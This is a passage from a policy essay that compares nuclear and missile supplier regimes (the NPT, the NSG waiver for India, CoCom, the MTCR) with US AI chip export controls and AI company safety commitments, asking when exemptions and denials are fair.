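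- internal monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
- a separate internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves, while the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

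The accord differs from Article VI in who made the promise and what they promised. Its commitments bind companies, which made them in a pact with their own president, and no foreign government gave up anything in exchange. The accord covers how carefully the companies build their models but does not limit how capable the models may become. A company could carry out all four layers fully and keep training stronger systems, and the US government could keep withholding them from foreigners. If a company broke the accord, people in India might have reason to fear its models, but India could not say that it had accepted restrictions because of the company's promise.

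The accord does provide for outside auditors, which Article VI never did for disarmament, but foreign governments would still depend on what the companies and Washington chose to show them. The administration's earlier scheme for reviewing frontier models was even more secretive, and outsiders cannot hold anyone to terms they have not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that companies had agreed to a framework the public could not see. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release.

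The closest thing to a promise made to a restricted state is the assurance against cut-offs that India said it received from Washington in June 2026. If the United States cut India off anyway, India would have a complaint much like Egypt's, but it would be about an unreliable supplier and would give India no grounds to demand that American companies slow down.

### If there is no promise, is there a complaint?

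An American official could treat all this as a complete defence. The United States has broken no promise because it made none. Other countries gave up nothing either, and India remains free to train its own models, buy Chinese ones or download whatever is available. The Action Plan even deserves some credit for candour, since nobody who read it could think that the United States meant to give up its lead, whereas the nuclear powers signed a treaty about disarmament and then kept their weapons.

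This defence answers the charge of bad faith but not the charge of unequal treatment. Without the kind of bargain that Tannenwald says underlies the NPT's inequality, a controlling state needs a relevant difference between the people it serves and the people it refuses. A wish to stay ahead does not provide one, because every state could have the same wish and it has no bearing on whether a customer is dangerous.

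A state needs more justification for making rules for others than for restricting its own country's exports. A government that only declines to sell its own country's products is using a freedom that most governments claim, and it doesn't have to offer the buyers it refuses anything in return. But the American chip rules also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, and the Action Plan calls for bringing other countries' protection measures into line. Once a state tells a third country's companies whom they may supply, it is making rules for others, and the fact that it promised nothing is a much weaker defense.

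The stated aim of dominance also makes the security argument harder to believe. When American officials say they are keeping chips from the Chinese military, they cite a relevant difference between China and most other buyers. But the plan also gives them economic reasons to restrict rivals, so an outsider cannot tell from the official explanation which reason is behind a given restriction.

An exact copy of Article VI, with the United States promising to use less, would not help most states restricted by AI controls, because they want access to ordinary chips and models. A promise of restraint makes more sense for systems that could endanger people everywhere, and some proposals for mutual limits on AI include one. States considering such an offer would do well to ask for a deadline, a way to measure progress, and inspectors who can visit both sides, none of which the non-nuclear states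 managed to get in 1968.

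## Exemptions for partners

States that follow the rules can also complain that others are exempted from them. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) waived its main condition of sale for India alone. India was the best-known critic of the nuclear order, and the group had been created in response to its 1974 nuclear test.

### The 2008 waiver

Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition for nuclear exports had been full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) notes that this cut off India, Pakistan and Israel from that trade. India could not comply without admitting inspectors to its weapons programme.

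In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, and the United States would resume nuclear trade. Tannenwald attributes much of the American interest to the prospect of sales for the US nuclear industry and closer strategic ties with India. But the other suppliers, then 45 governments in all, also had to agree to the deal.

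The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell nuclear and dual-use goods to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. It lists seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

- deciding to separate its civilian facilities and declare them to the IAEA;
- negotiating a safeguards agreement for those facilities;
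- promising to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, for the same facilities;
- not transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to states without it, and supporting efforts to limit its spread;
- setting up effective export controls;
- bringing its control lists into line with the group's and promising to follow the group's guidelines;
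- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and its readiness to work towards a treaty ending production of bomb material.

Some of these steps required little change from India. It had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and it chose which facilities to classify as civilian, including 14 of its 22 power reactors. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* calls the Additional Protocol largely symbolic for India, because India would keep a weapons sector closed to inspectors. India did not have to sign the test ban treaty, stop making bomb material or limit its arsenal.

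India's pledge on enrichment is hard to reconcile with the charge of nuclear apartheid. India already had the technology, and it promised to help keep it from states that lacked it. After decades of attacking such divisions between states, India accepted one that favoured it. This weakens its standing to complain but does not refute the original charge.

### How 45 governments agreed

Six members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland) led calls for trade to end if India tested again and for a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption. On the second day of the meeting, its foreign minister tried to reassure the six by reaffirming India's test moratorium and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first (Mukherjee 2008, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab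 Mukherjee*). One European diplomat told a journalist that this statement was the turning point (Varadarajan 2008, *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*).

Pressure overcame much of the remaining opposition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out late into the night, while China said it needed clearance from Beijing. An Indian official told Varadarajan that the holdouts were a problem as a group, but that none wanted to be "the last man standing", so Washington and New Delhi pressed them one at a time. Pacific Forum (2019) recounts that Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao, and that the Chinese delegation stayed away on the last day. A European diplomat said that several countries had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Another diplomat told Reuters that complete silence greeted the final decision.

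The consensus rule let any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group block the waiver for India, but only if it was willing to stand alone against the United States. New Zealand declared that another Indian test would void the exemption, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The waiver itself contains no such condition and only commits members to meet and consult. If India did test, a collective cut-off would also need consensus, so one friendly government could block it, though each supplier could still stop its own sales.

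### Pakistan and the treaty's own members

Pakistan objected to India's safeguards terms but also asked for the same terms. *IAEA safeguards grant India nuclear weapons status* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports a July 2008 letter in which Pakistan warned that India could divert imported fuel to weapons. In the same letter, Pakistan said the Indian model should not discriminate and should apply to states such as Pakistan.

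Zamir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva, argued in Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance* that even if India diverts none of the uranium it imports, it can use those imports to fuel its civilian reactors and free its own scarce uranium for bombs. The interviewer pointed out that a waiver for Pakistan would hardly correct this, since Pakistan did not seem to have the same shortage. Akram replied that the principle mattered more, because Pakistan had as much right to a nuclear capability as India. Pakistan was then blocking talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, and he said it would let them start if it received a waiver.

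Egypt, a treaty member, saw Pakistan as one of the favoured states. Its UN ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, then chairman of the Non-Aligned Movement, complained in remarks quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that India, Israel and Pakistan had a free pass to make nuclear weapons without the obligations of treaty members. Egypt's complaint is stronger than Pakistan's because Egypt had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while India could now buy reactors and keep its arsenal. Tannenwald concludes that staying outside the treaty can benefit a country.

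India has continued to benefit from exemptions. Australia used to refuse to supply India with uranium because India had not signed the NPT, but in July 2026 the two governments finalised a deal for Australian uranium, according to *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (Mukherji, 2026).

### India's bid for a seat

India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, and Pakistan applied soon after. India already had most of the benefits of membership, according to Reuters' *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club*. It lacked a vote on the rules, including the power to keep Pakistan out. China's chief arms control official, quoted in ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*, called signing the NPT "a pillar". Dawn reported that most of the other holdouts also disliked admitting a state outside the treaty.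 If the group did admit one, they wanted criteria that applied equally to everyone, not a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally. The members met in Seoul that June and put off a decision, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, circulated a draft list of nine commitments for applicants outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* objects that the list required nothing of India beyond what it had promised in 2008, and did not even require applicants to sign the test ban treaty. Even if Pakistan had met all nine commitments and joined, it would still have needed its own waiver to buy nuclear goods. Grossi's draft did include an understanding that a state outside the treaty, once admitted,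 would not veto the admission of another.

India is still waiting to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group ten years after applying. In a June 2026 joint statement, quoted in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's membership. EurAsian Times, in *China’s “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle*, doubts that a new Indian law making it easier for foreign nuclear companies to enter the market will persuade China to drop its opposition. In May, Argentina, which chairs the group, reported on the group's recent work to the NPT review conference. The report, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), covered control lists, a review of enrichment technology and a seminar for African states, but did not mention India's application.

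### Israel and Iran

Israel never received a waiver like India's, so the 1992 rule still keeps it out of most nuclear trade. The charge of favouritism concerns how states that seek the bomb are treated. Israel has nuclear weapons and faces few penalties for them, while Iran has suffered sanctions and war over a programme that had not produced a weapon. Tannenwald reports that non-nuclear states see Iran as punished for attempting roughly what Israel and India did.

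The contrast sharpened in 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, after years of unanswered questions about traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Both countries attacked Iran again in February 2026. Thus a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty and one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers had both attacked a member that had no nuclear weapons.

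The reply is that Iran, unlike Israel, joined the NPT, renouncing nuclear weapons and agreeing to declare all its nuclear material. Enriching uranium for peaceful purposes does not break the treaty, but hiding material from inspectors breaks Iran's safeguards agreement. By June 2025 Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and far above what a power reactor needs.

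This is a good defence of the IAEA, which cannot find Israel in breach of duties that Israel never accepted, but a poor defence of the bombing. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute provides for a report to the UN Security Council and gives no other state a right to attack. Israel itself appealed to self-defence against a threat to its existence. If danger was the reason, whether an Iranian bomb would be more dangerous than an Israeli one matters much more than which agreements each country signed. Arguments that it would be include Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction and their arming of militias, but Arab governments that want Israel to disarm would not accept that Israel's arsenal is harmless.

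In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling inspectors. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not declare a breach or refer the matter to the Security Council. There were good reasons for leniency, since the quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated. It is less clear whether an adversary of the United States would have been treated the same way.

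### Submarines and trusted allies

Under the AUKUS pact, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors use highly enriched uranium suitable for bombs, and inspectors cannot check the fuel in the usual way while a submarine is at sea. Australia would be the first non-nuclear-weapon state to operate its own submarines on such fuel.

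Australia did not need anyone to waive a rule for its nuclear-powered submarines, though China calls the arrangement a double standard. The standard safeguards agreement lets any non-nuclear-weapon party take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use other than explosives, on terms it arranges with the IAEA. Australia says that the reactors will arrive as sealed units and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Brazil is also developing a nuclear submarine and would need a similar arrangement. If the IAEA offers Brazil equally good terms for equally good assurances, Australia will have used an option open to others. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned naval reactors. Australia's supporters would probably object if Iran tried to use the provision. To be consistent, they would have to base their objection on Iran's safeguards record, not its alliances.

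Others want nonproliferation policy to take alliances into account openly. Lee (2026), a South Korean researcher, argues in *Encourage Security Debates* that "alliances require differentiated trust". Lee complains that nonproliferation experts discourage even academic debate in South Korea and Japan about nuclear submarines or nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly, while China, Russia and North Korea enlarge their actual arsenals with little penalty. Lee says that Japan has been able to build a bomb for decades without weakening the norm against proliferation, and that South Korea has kept its nonproliferation promise for nearly fifty years next to a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour.

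Lee's best evidence is about conduct, and it would count just as much for a country with no American alliance. Restraint and openness make a bomb less likely, so they are relevant to how much trust a state deserves. An alliance may add some security against a secret programme, because the ally could lose the American protection it depends on. But alliances can end faster than nuclear know-how disappears. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor when the shah was its ally. It has also treated its allies inconsistently. Tannenwald records that in 2013 South Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that Washington let Japan reprocess nuclear fuel but would not let them.

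### Earned exceptions and favours

An exemption can be fair because a state's record is some evidence of what it will do with a reactor, much as a doctor's training is evidence of how they will use morphine. Krepon (2016), in *Club Membership*, argues that new members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group need not belong to the NPT, because actions that support the treaty's aims matter more. Parekh (2026), in *India’s Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, argues for India's membership on this basis. India has not spread weapons technology to others, whereas the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan supplied it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Akram disputes the contrast and points to American sanctions on India for proliferation offences, but he names no case comparable to Khan's.

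The deal can also be defended on practical grounds, because India was not going to disarm to buy reactors and the alternative was to leave it wholly outside the nonproliferation regime. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, strongly supported the deal, which brought more facilities under inspection. India's safeguards agreement took effect in 2009 and its Additional Protocol in 2014.

The Arms Control Association, however, links the waiver to faster production of bomb material in Pakistan. Goldschmidt (2011) wrote that nuclear policy specialists widely believed it had damaged the regime's credibility. The waiver also made it harder to object when China kept selling reactors to Pakistan, under what Akram calls a grandfather clause for cooperation that predated China's membership of the group.

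One way to tell an earned exception from a favour is to ask whether the suppliers stated their criteria in advance and would apply them to any state that met them. The 2008 waiver meets neither condition. The United States chose India first, and the text then listed what India had done or agreed to do, so no other state can apply under it. Pakistan might well have failed to meet published criteria because of Khan, but it would have known why and what it needed to change. Akram called for such a "criteria-based approach", open to all three nuclear-armed states that had never joined the treaty. Grossi's list was general in form, but a general list can still be a favour if the drafter starts from one candidate's record.

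China's condition that applicants sign the NPT does better on this test because it is public and every state can meet it, though India would have to disarm first. But such a condition can still be a poor guide to danger. Iraq signed the treaty and still ran a secret weapons programme. China also applies the condition inconsistently, since it insists that India sign before joining but supplies reactors to Pakistan without requiring the same.

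### Partners in AI

The AI Diffusion Rule would have passed part of this test, since its quotas were public and middle-tier governments knew how to double theirs. But it set out no comparable way into the top tier, and a single principle could not easily explain the choice of the eighteen countries in it. Poland, for example, was in the middle tier even though it is a NATO ally and a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

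The June 2026 releases of Anthropic's Mythos model to named partners did worse, because they came without published criteria. A bank in Mumbai could not find out how to qualify, and an approved American bank could not tell what would get it removed. The assurance to India about "trusted partners" gave no criteria either. A fairer scheme would publish its requirements, such as screening staff, keeping records of use and allowing audits, and admit any organisation that met them. Officials could answer that criteria take time to write and may show an attacker what to fake, which is a reasonable defence of a rushed decision in the first weeks but not of a permanent system.

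Governments have one reason to be more generous with AI models than with nuclear goods. A provider that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw access within minutes, whereas a supplier cannot take back a reactor it has built or knowledge it has passed on. If a mistake is easy to stop, it makes sense to give an unfamiliar customer access. Some harm would still be irreversible, since a customer could use the model to find a serious software flaw before anyone noticed. The customer also risks losing access suddenly.

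### Exceptions for sale

American chip sales to China do not fit the complaint that exemptions go to partners, because China is a declared adversary. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and similar chips to China in return for permission to resume those sales. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 there in return for 25 per cent. The government then arranged to collect the money through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

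There is a case for selling chips to China apart from the money. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded Trump that it was better for China to rely on American chips than to go without them, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese companies had kept producing strong models despite the controls, and customers who are refused American chips can buy from a Chinese chipmaker instead. If they do, a strict ban might delay China only briefly while strengthening a rival chip industry.

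Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term disagreed, and wrote to Lutnick that the H20 sales endangered America's economic and military lead in AI. Lutnick's remark about addiction recalled the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century, and Chinese officials responded by telling developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. It is harder to defend selling the H200 than the H20, because officials can no longer say that China is getting only a weak chip.

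Whether or not the sales are wise, the fee is hard to reconcile with the security reasons for the controls. A chip that would help the Chinese military design weapons will help just as much after Nvidia has paid the US government 25 per cent. If the chip is safe to sell, there was no security reason to restrict it, and the payment is simply a tax. Officials did not base the percentage on any published estimate of risk, which weakens the argument that the revenue compensates the United States for a small risk. They also charged more for the H200, a stronger chip, without showing that the higher payment made it any safer.

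An exception for good conduct gives the buyer a reason to behave well. The suppliers' bargain with India had commercial motives too, but India agreed to inspections, export controls and a halt to testing, which all have some bearing on proliferation. In the chip deals, the seller pays the government and the buyer need not change anything in return. The government also gains a financial interest in approving more sales, which makes its judgement of the danger harder to trust. When it next tells India or France that a restriction is about security, they can reasonably ask whether it would lift the restriction in return for payment.

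The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule is easier to defend than the payment because its conditions are public and concern where the chips might end up. It sets a performance limit for the chips and requires independent testing in the United States and checks on the buyer's customers. If these conditions are strict enough to make the sales safe, the government could keep them and drop the payment.

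## Supplier clubs and the denial of civilian technology

An exemption is worth having only because a few countries control goods that others want to buy. Most governments never get one and must follow the supplier groups' ordinary rules. They complain that exporters wrote these rules without including buyers, and that the rules hold back civilian industry as well as weapons.

### How a supplier group handles a sale

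The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) explains its procedure in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a paper circulated by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The group's "trigger list" covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. An order for any of these triggers a demand for inspections in the buyer's country. The buyer's government must also give formal assurances, including a promise not to pass the most sensitive items to another country without the seller's consent. A second list covers dual-use goods. Since 2004, members have also agreed to control unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

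Each government in the group decides on its own exporters' applications, so the group never votes on a sale. But members report their refusals to one another in denial notices. Under a guideline reproduced by EDAM (2012), suppliers should be especially cautious with sensitive nuclear technology if more than one member has a current denial notice against companies in the buyer's country. Two governments' suspicions about particular firms can thus count against a whole country, which may have no chance to reply because the members' meetings are confidential.

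The NSG's paper acknowledges outsiders' concern about requirements "made without their participation". It replies that members have always aimed to prevent proliferation and help peaceful trade, but that defends their motives and doesn't address the complaint about procedure. Its better argument is that most members import nuclear goods themselves and must give the same assurances as everyone else. An importing member such as Argentina therefore has a reason to keep the rules tolerable. But Argentina, unlike non-members such as Indonesia, can also block a change that would hurt it.

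The group says that its members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside inspection. This suggests that the nuclear rules have done little harm to civilian development in most developing countries, but it doesn't account for paperwork or for orders that companies never placed because they expected a refusal. Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, told Indian manufacturers that machine-tool makers had to certify that imports as ordinary as limit switches would not go to the army or police.

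### CoCom's lists and exceptions

The members of CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War, judged individual sales together. CoCom's industrial list had three grades. Members could sell the most sensitive goods to Communist countries only with a special exception, others up to a fixed quantity, and the rest if they kept track of how the buyer used them. According to one estimate in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

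A company that wanted an exception from CoCom applied to its own government, which put the case to the other members. Any member could block the request, but they nearly always agreed. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases, although it had also submitted more than a third of the year's requests. American firms led the world in computers, which made up most of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved.

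The allies complained more about delay than about refusal. CoCom was supposed to decide within 18 days, but the United States often took much longer, and American auditors found that the US delegation frequently could not explain why. The United States also required a second licence for re-exports, so a French company that had bought American equipment had to apply to the US Commerce Department before reselling it, as if it were an American company. French officials said this gave American firms a double advantage, because they could sell to the East through their European subsidiaries while the United States delayed their French competitors.

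The evidence of favouritism is mixed. American executives made the opposite complaint, that European and Japanese companies won sales because their governments interpreted the rules loosely. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French firm eventually got the contract. A system designed to favour American business would be unlikely to produce that result. Still, a French exporter can lose a sale to a slow bureaucracy whether or not anyone intended it, and France had no say in how Washington ran its licensing office.

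### The China differential

CoCom also treated its targets unequally. In December 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, the United States imposed a complete embargo on it (ChinaTalk, *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*). The allies did not go that far, but through a special China Committee they agreed to restrict more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the "China differential". The differential widened in 1954, after the fighting in Korea had ended, because CoCom shortened the Soviet list (Kalijarvi 1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*).

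A CIA analysis from the period attributed the pressure for change largely to commercial interests in Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. But those four governments, with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also argued on principle that the same criteria should apply to China and the Soviet bloc. They had a good case, because the Soviet Union was the stronger military power and could pass goods on to China, then its ally.

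Britain, which had trading interests in Hong Kong to protect, pressed hardest for change. In May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that the government wanted to eliminate the differential, according to Hansard's *Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Talks in Paris failed a few days later. "We are not going to fritter about with this problem," a junior minister said, as quoted in Papers Past's *Trade with China*. At the end of the month Britain dropped the differential on its own. Other members followed, but the United States kept its total embargo. CoCom's consensus rule had let Washington block the change, but since no treaty bound the members, Britain could stop applying the stricter list, an option that a country under embargo does not have.

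### An embargo with no universal norm

CoCom's members openly wanted to keep the Communist states militarily weaker than themselves. They never told Moscow that the embargo was for everyone's good, so it would have made little sense for Moscow to accuse them of applying their own standard unequally. The NPT is more open to that charge because it presents the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to all, so its defenders have to explain why five states may keep theirs. Supporters of an embargo on a rival have to show instead that the rivalry is serious and that the listed goods matter to it.

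An embargo also loses its justification when the rivalry ends. The members closed CoCom in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia as a founding member. Updates to its control lists also need consensus, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report accusations that Russia has blocked them. Admitting more states made the group more representative but the lists harder to change. That is probably one reason Washington negotiated its chip restrictions directly with Japan and the Netherlands.

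### The Cray computers and PARAM

In the 1980s, India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India could use it to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for a $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

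The United States agreed to sell India the one-processor Cray X-MP/14 but not the two-processor X-MP/24. An Indian minister told parliament that the smaller machine used the same technology as the larger one and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). India's weather service received the X-MP/14 in 1988. Siddhartha notes that American officials monitored its use on site.

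A second sale failed. Auerbach's 1993 report, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes a $10 million Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its use for weapons, and India withdrew from the deal in December 1992. In March 1993 the computer was still on the factory floor, and Cray could not find another buyer for its 11-year-old technology.

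India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer. It launched a national supercomputing programme in 1987, and UNIDO cites the delays over the first Cray as a major motive. A new government centre, C-DAC, opened in 1988 and produced its first machine, PARAM, within three years. PARAM linked many cheap, readily available processors so that they could work on different parts of a problem at the same time. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that this took 300 person-years of work and cost 370 million rupees, when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million.

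Auerbach reports that by 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray, though far less powerful than Cray's best machines. The PARAM cost about $350,000, and C-DAC had sold PARAMs to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. The comparison probably overstates PARAM's power, because a parallel machine reaches its full speed only on problems that divide neatly into parts.

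Both sides said the episode proved them right. Gary Milhollin, an American arms-control advocate, said the policy was vindicated because it had forced India to build its own computer. He argued that you don't sell someone an assault rifle because he can make a pistol. But India's machine was apparently more powerful than the one Washington had withheld, and it came without American monitors. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that India's main nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory built supercomputers for strategic work because the United States had barred them from using the Cray.

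The monitoring had done some good. Auerbach cites an Indian newspaper report that engineers working on a combat aircraft and on missiles had been turned away from the weather service's Cray supercomputer. Cray presented this as evidence that safeguards worked, but it was also evidence that the Pentagon's worry about military demand was reasonable. When Washington refused the second machine, it gave up the chance to monitor how India would use it.

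The United States relaxed its computer controls markedly in October 1995. India also wanted to choose its customers once it had technology worth withholding, and six months before that, by Siddhartha's account, it had put parallel supercomputers on its own list of goods that need an export licence.

### The rocket engines

In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos for two cryogenic rocket stages and the technology to make more. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and India needed them to launch heavy communications satellites. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) gives the price as 2.35 billion rupees, or about $120 million.

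The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a supplier group that seven states founded in 1987. As Ozga (1994) explains in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, its members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting rockets able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, or their main components, and ruled out exporting the factories to make them. The guidelines say they are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as these could not contribute to delivering nuclear weapons. Nearly any large space rocket could, so this assurance means little to a country building one.

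On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed a two-year ban on imports from the Russian and Indian space agencies, government contracts with them, and trade with them in American-licensed goods. It offered to consider lifting the sanctions if the agencies ended their rocket engine deal (US State Department, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). It also offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and a part in the space station. In July 1993 Russia announced that it would supply finished engines but no technology. The revised contract covered seven engines, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*.

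Indian critics saw a double standard. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*, S. K. Singh, a former foreign secretary, asked what entitled the Americans "to say they will have missiles and nobody else will". But India could not claim that the rule surprised it. The Week calculates that the engine's total thrust over time was about fifty times the regime's limit, and it quotes an ISRO official who had warned his colleagues to expect sanctions.

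The case for applying the rule to this engine is less clear. The Week notes that no country had fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. Cryogenic fuel has to stay extremely cold and is hard to store in a rocket, so it suits a planned satellite launch much better than a weapon that must be ready at short notice. But engineers can carry skills from one programme to another. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) says that India's space and missile programmes were entirely separate, but Siddhartha's chronology records that a public lecture in 1990 revealed links between them.

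Money was also at stake. Yuri Koptev, who led Russia's side in the talks, told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that cancelling the deal would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in satellite launches. He also expected to earn more from American space projects than from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). This is good evidence of Russia's motives but much weaker evidence of Washington's. Whatever the Americans intended, the decision protected established launch companies from a rival.

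### What denial cost India

ISRO began work on its own cryogenic engine in 1993. On the first test flight, in April 2010, the engine failed to ignite and India lost the satellite. The engine first flew successfully on 5 January 2014. SpaceNews reports a development cost of 3.36 billion rupees, then about $54 million, which was less than half the dollar value of the Soviet contract. The delay hurt India more than the expense, since for two decades it paid foreign companies to launch its heavier satellites.

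Denial explains only part of that delay. The Space Review warns against a "victimization" story and points to ISRO's own technical problems, including trouble with alloys and turbines and failures in other rocket stages. India also had the Russian engines to fly in the meantime. But the cancelled contract would have given India help from people who had already built such an engine, which would have made the work easier.

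The two cases show that denial does more than produce home-grown substitutes. C-DAC could buy PARAM's processors on the open market and only had to work out how to combine them, whereas ISRO could not buy the know-how it needed from anyone. A substitute may also fall behind again. India started another national supercomputing mission in 2015, and Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, lists one of its leading machines as 75th in the world. Goswami thinks denial made India more capable in the long run but also diverted money and skilled people from other kinds of development.

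Supplier controls may have partly succeeded even where the target country developed its own substitutes. Ozga credits the MTCR with slowing India's missile programme and says that such controls can delay a determined state but not stop it. A delay is useful if somebody uses the time, for example to negotiate limits. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so it is hard to argue that the years gained in South Asia led to a settlement.

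### May a seller simply decline?

Suppliers can answer that no country has a right to another's supercomputer, and that a seller who refuses takes nothing the buyer owned. Nuclear goods are a partial exception, because the NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology. But India had not joined the NPT, and the treaty does not cover computers or rockets.

Suppliers also say they cannot sort dual-use goods by the buyer's stated purpose. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* reports that goods states had obtained for peaceful purposes played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation. India's 1974 test was one such case. American officials therefore had good reason not to rely on an Indian promise about a supercomputer in 1986, even though the monsoon forecasting was genuine.

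This is a strong defence of one seller's caution, but it weakens when all the sellers agree. A country refused by one supplier can try another, but a refusal by every supplier works much like a law. Suppliers do need to coordinate, since otherwise one of them will make the sale and the refusal will achieve nothing. But a group with that much power owes buyers more than a single seller does. It could at least publish its reasons and let a refused country respond.

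The seller's defence does not fit the rocket case, because the United States was not the seller. It punished Russia and India for a deal between the two of them. Ozga notes that the American sanctions law of 1990 applied to transfers between parties outside the regime. Russia was not a member but had agreed to abide by the guidelines, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so Washington had some basis for holding it to them. It had less basis for punishing India, which rejected the regime as discriminatory. Washington could still argue, on grounds other than a seller's, that missile proliferation endangered everyone.

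### CoCom's form and the NPT's language

American chip controls look much like CoCom's. They set technical thresholds, target named rivals and depend on the cooperation of a few allies that make essential equipment. But officials often defend them in the language of the NPT, as in the warning of "unchecked proliferation" in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Bhandari observes that the older supplier groups rest mainly on nonproliferation norms, while American controls are increasingly meant to keep the United States a generation or two ahead of rivals.

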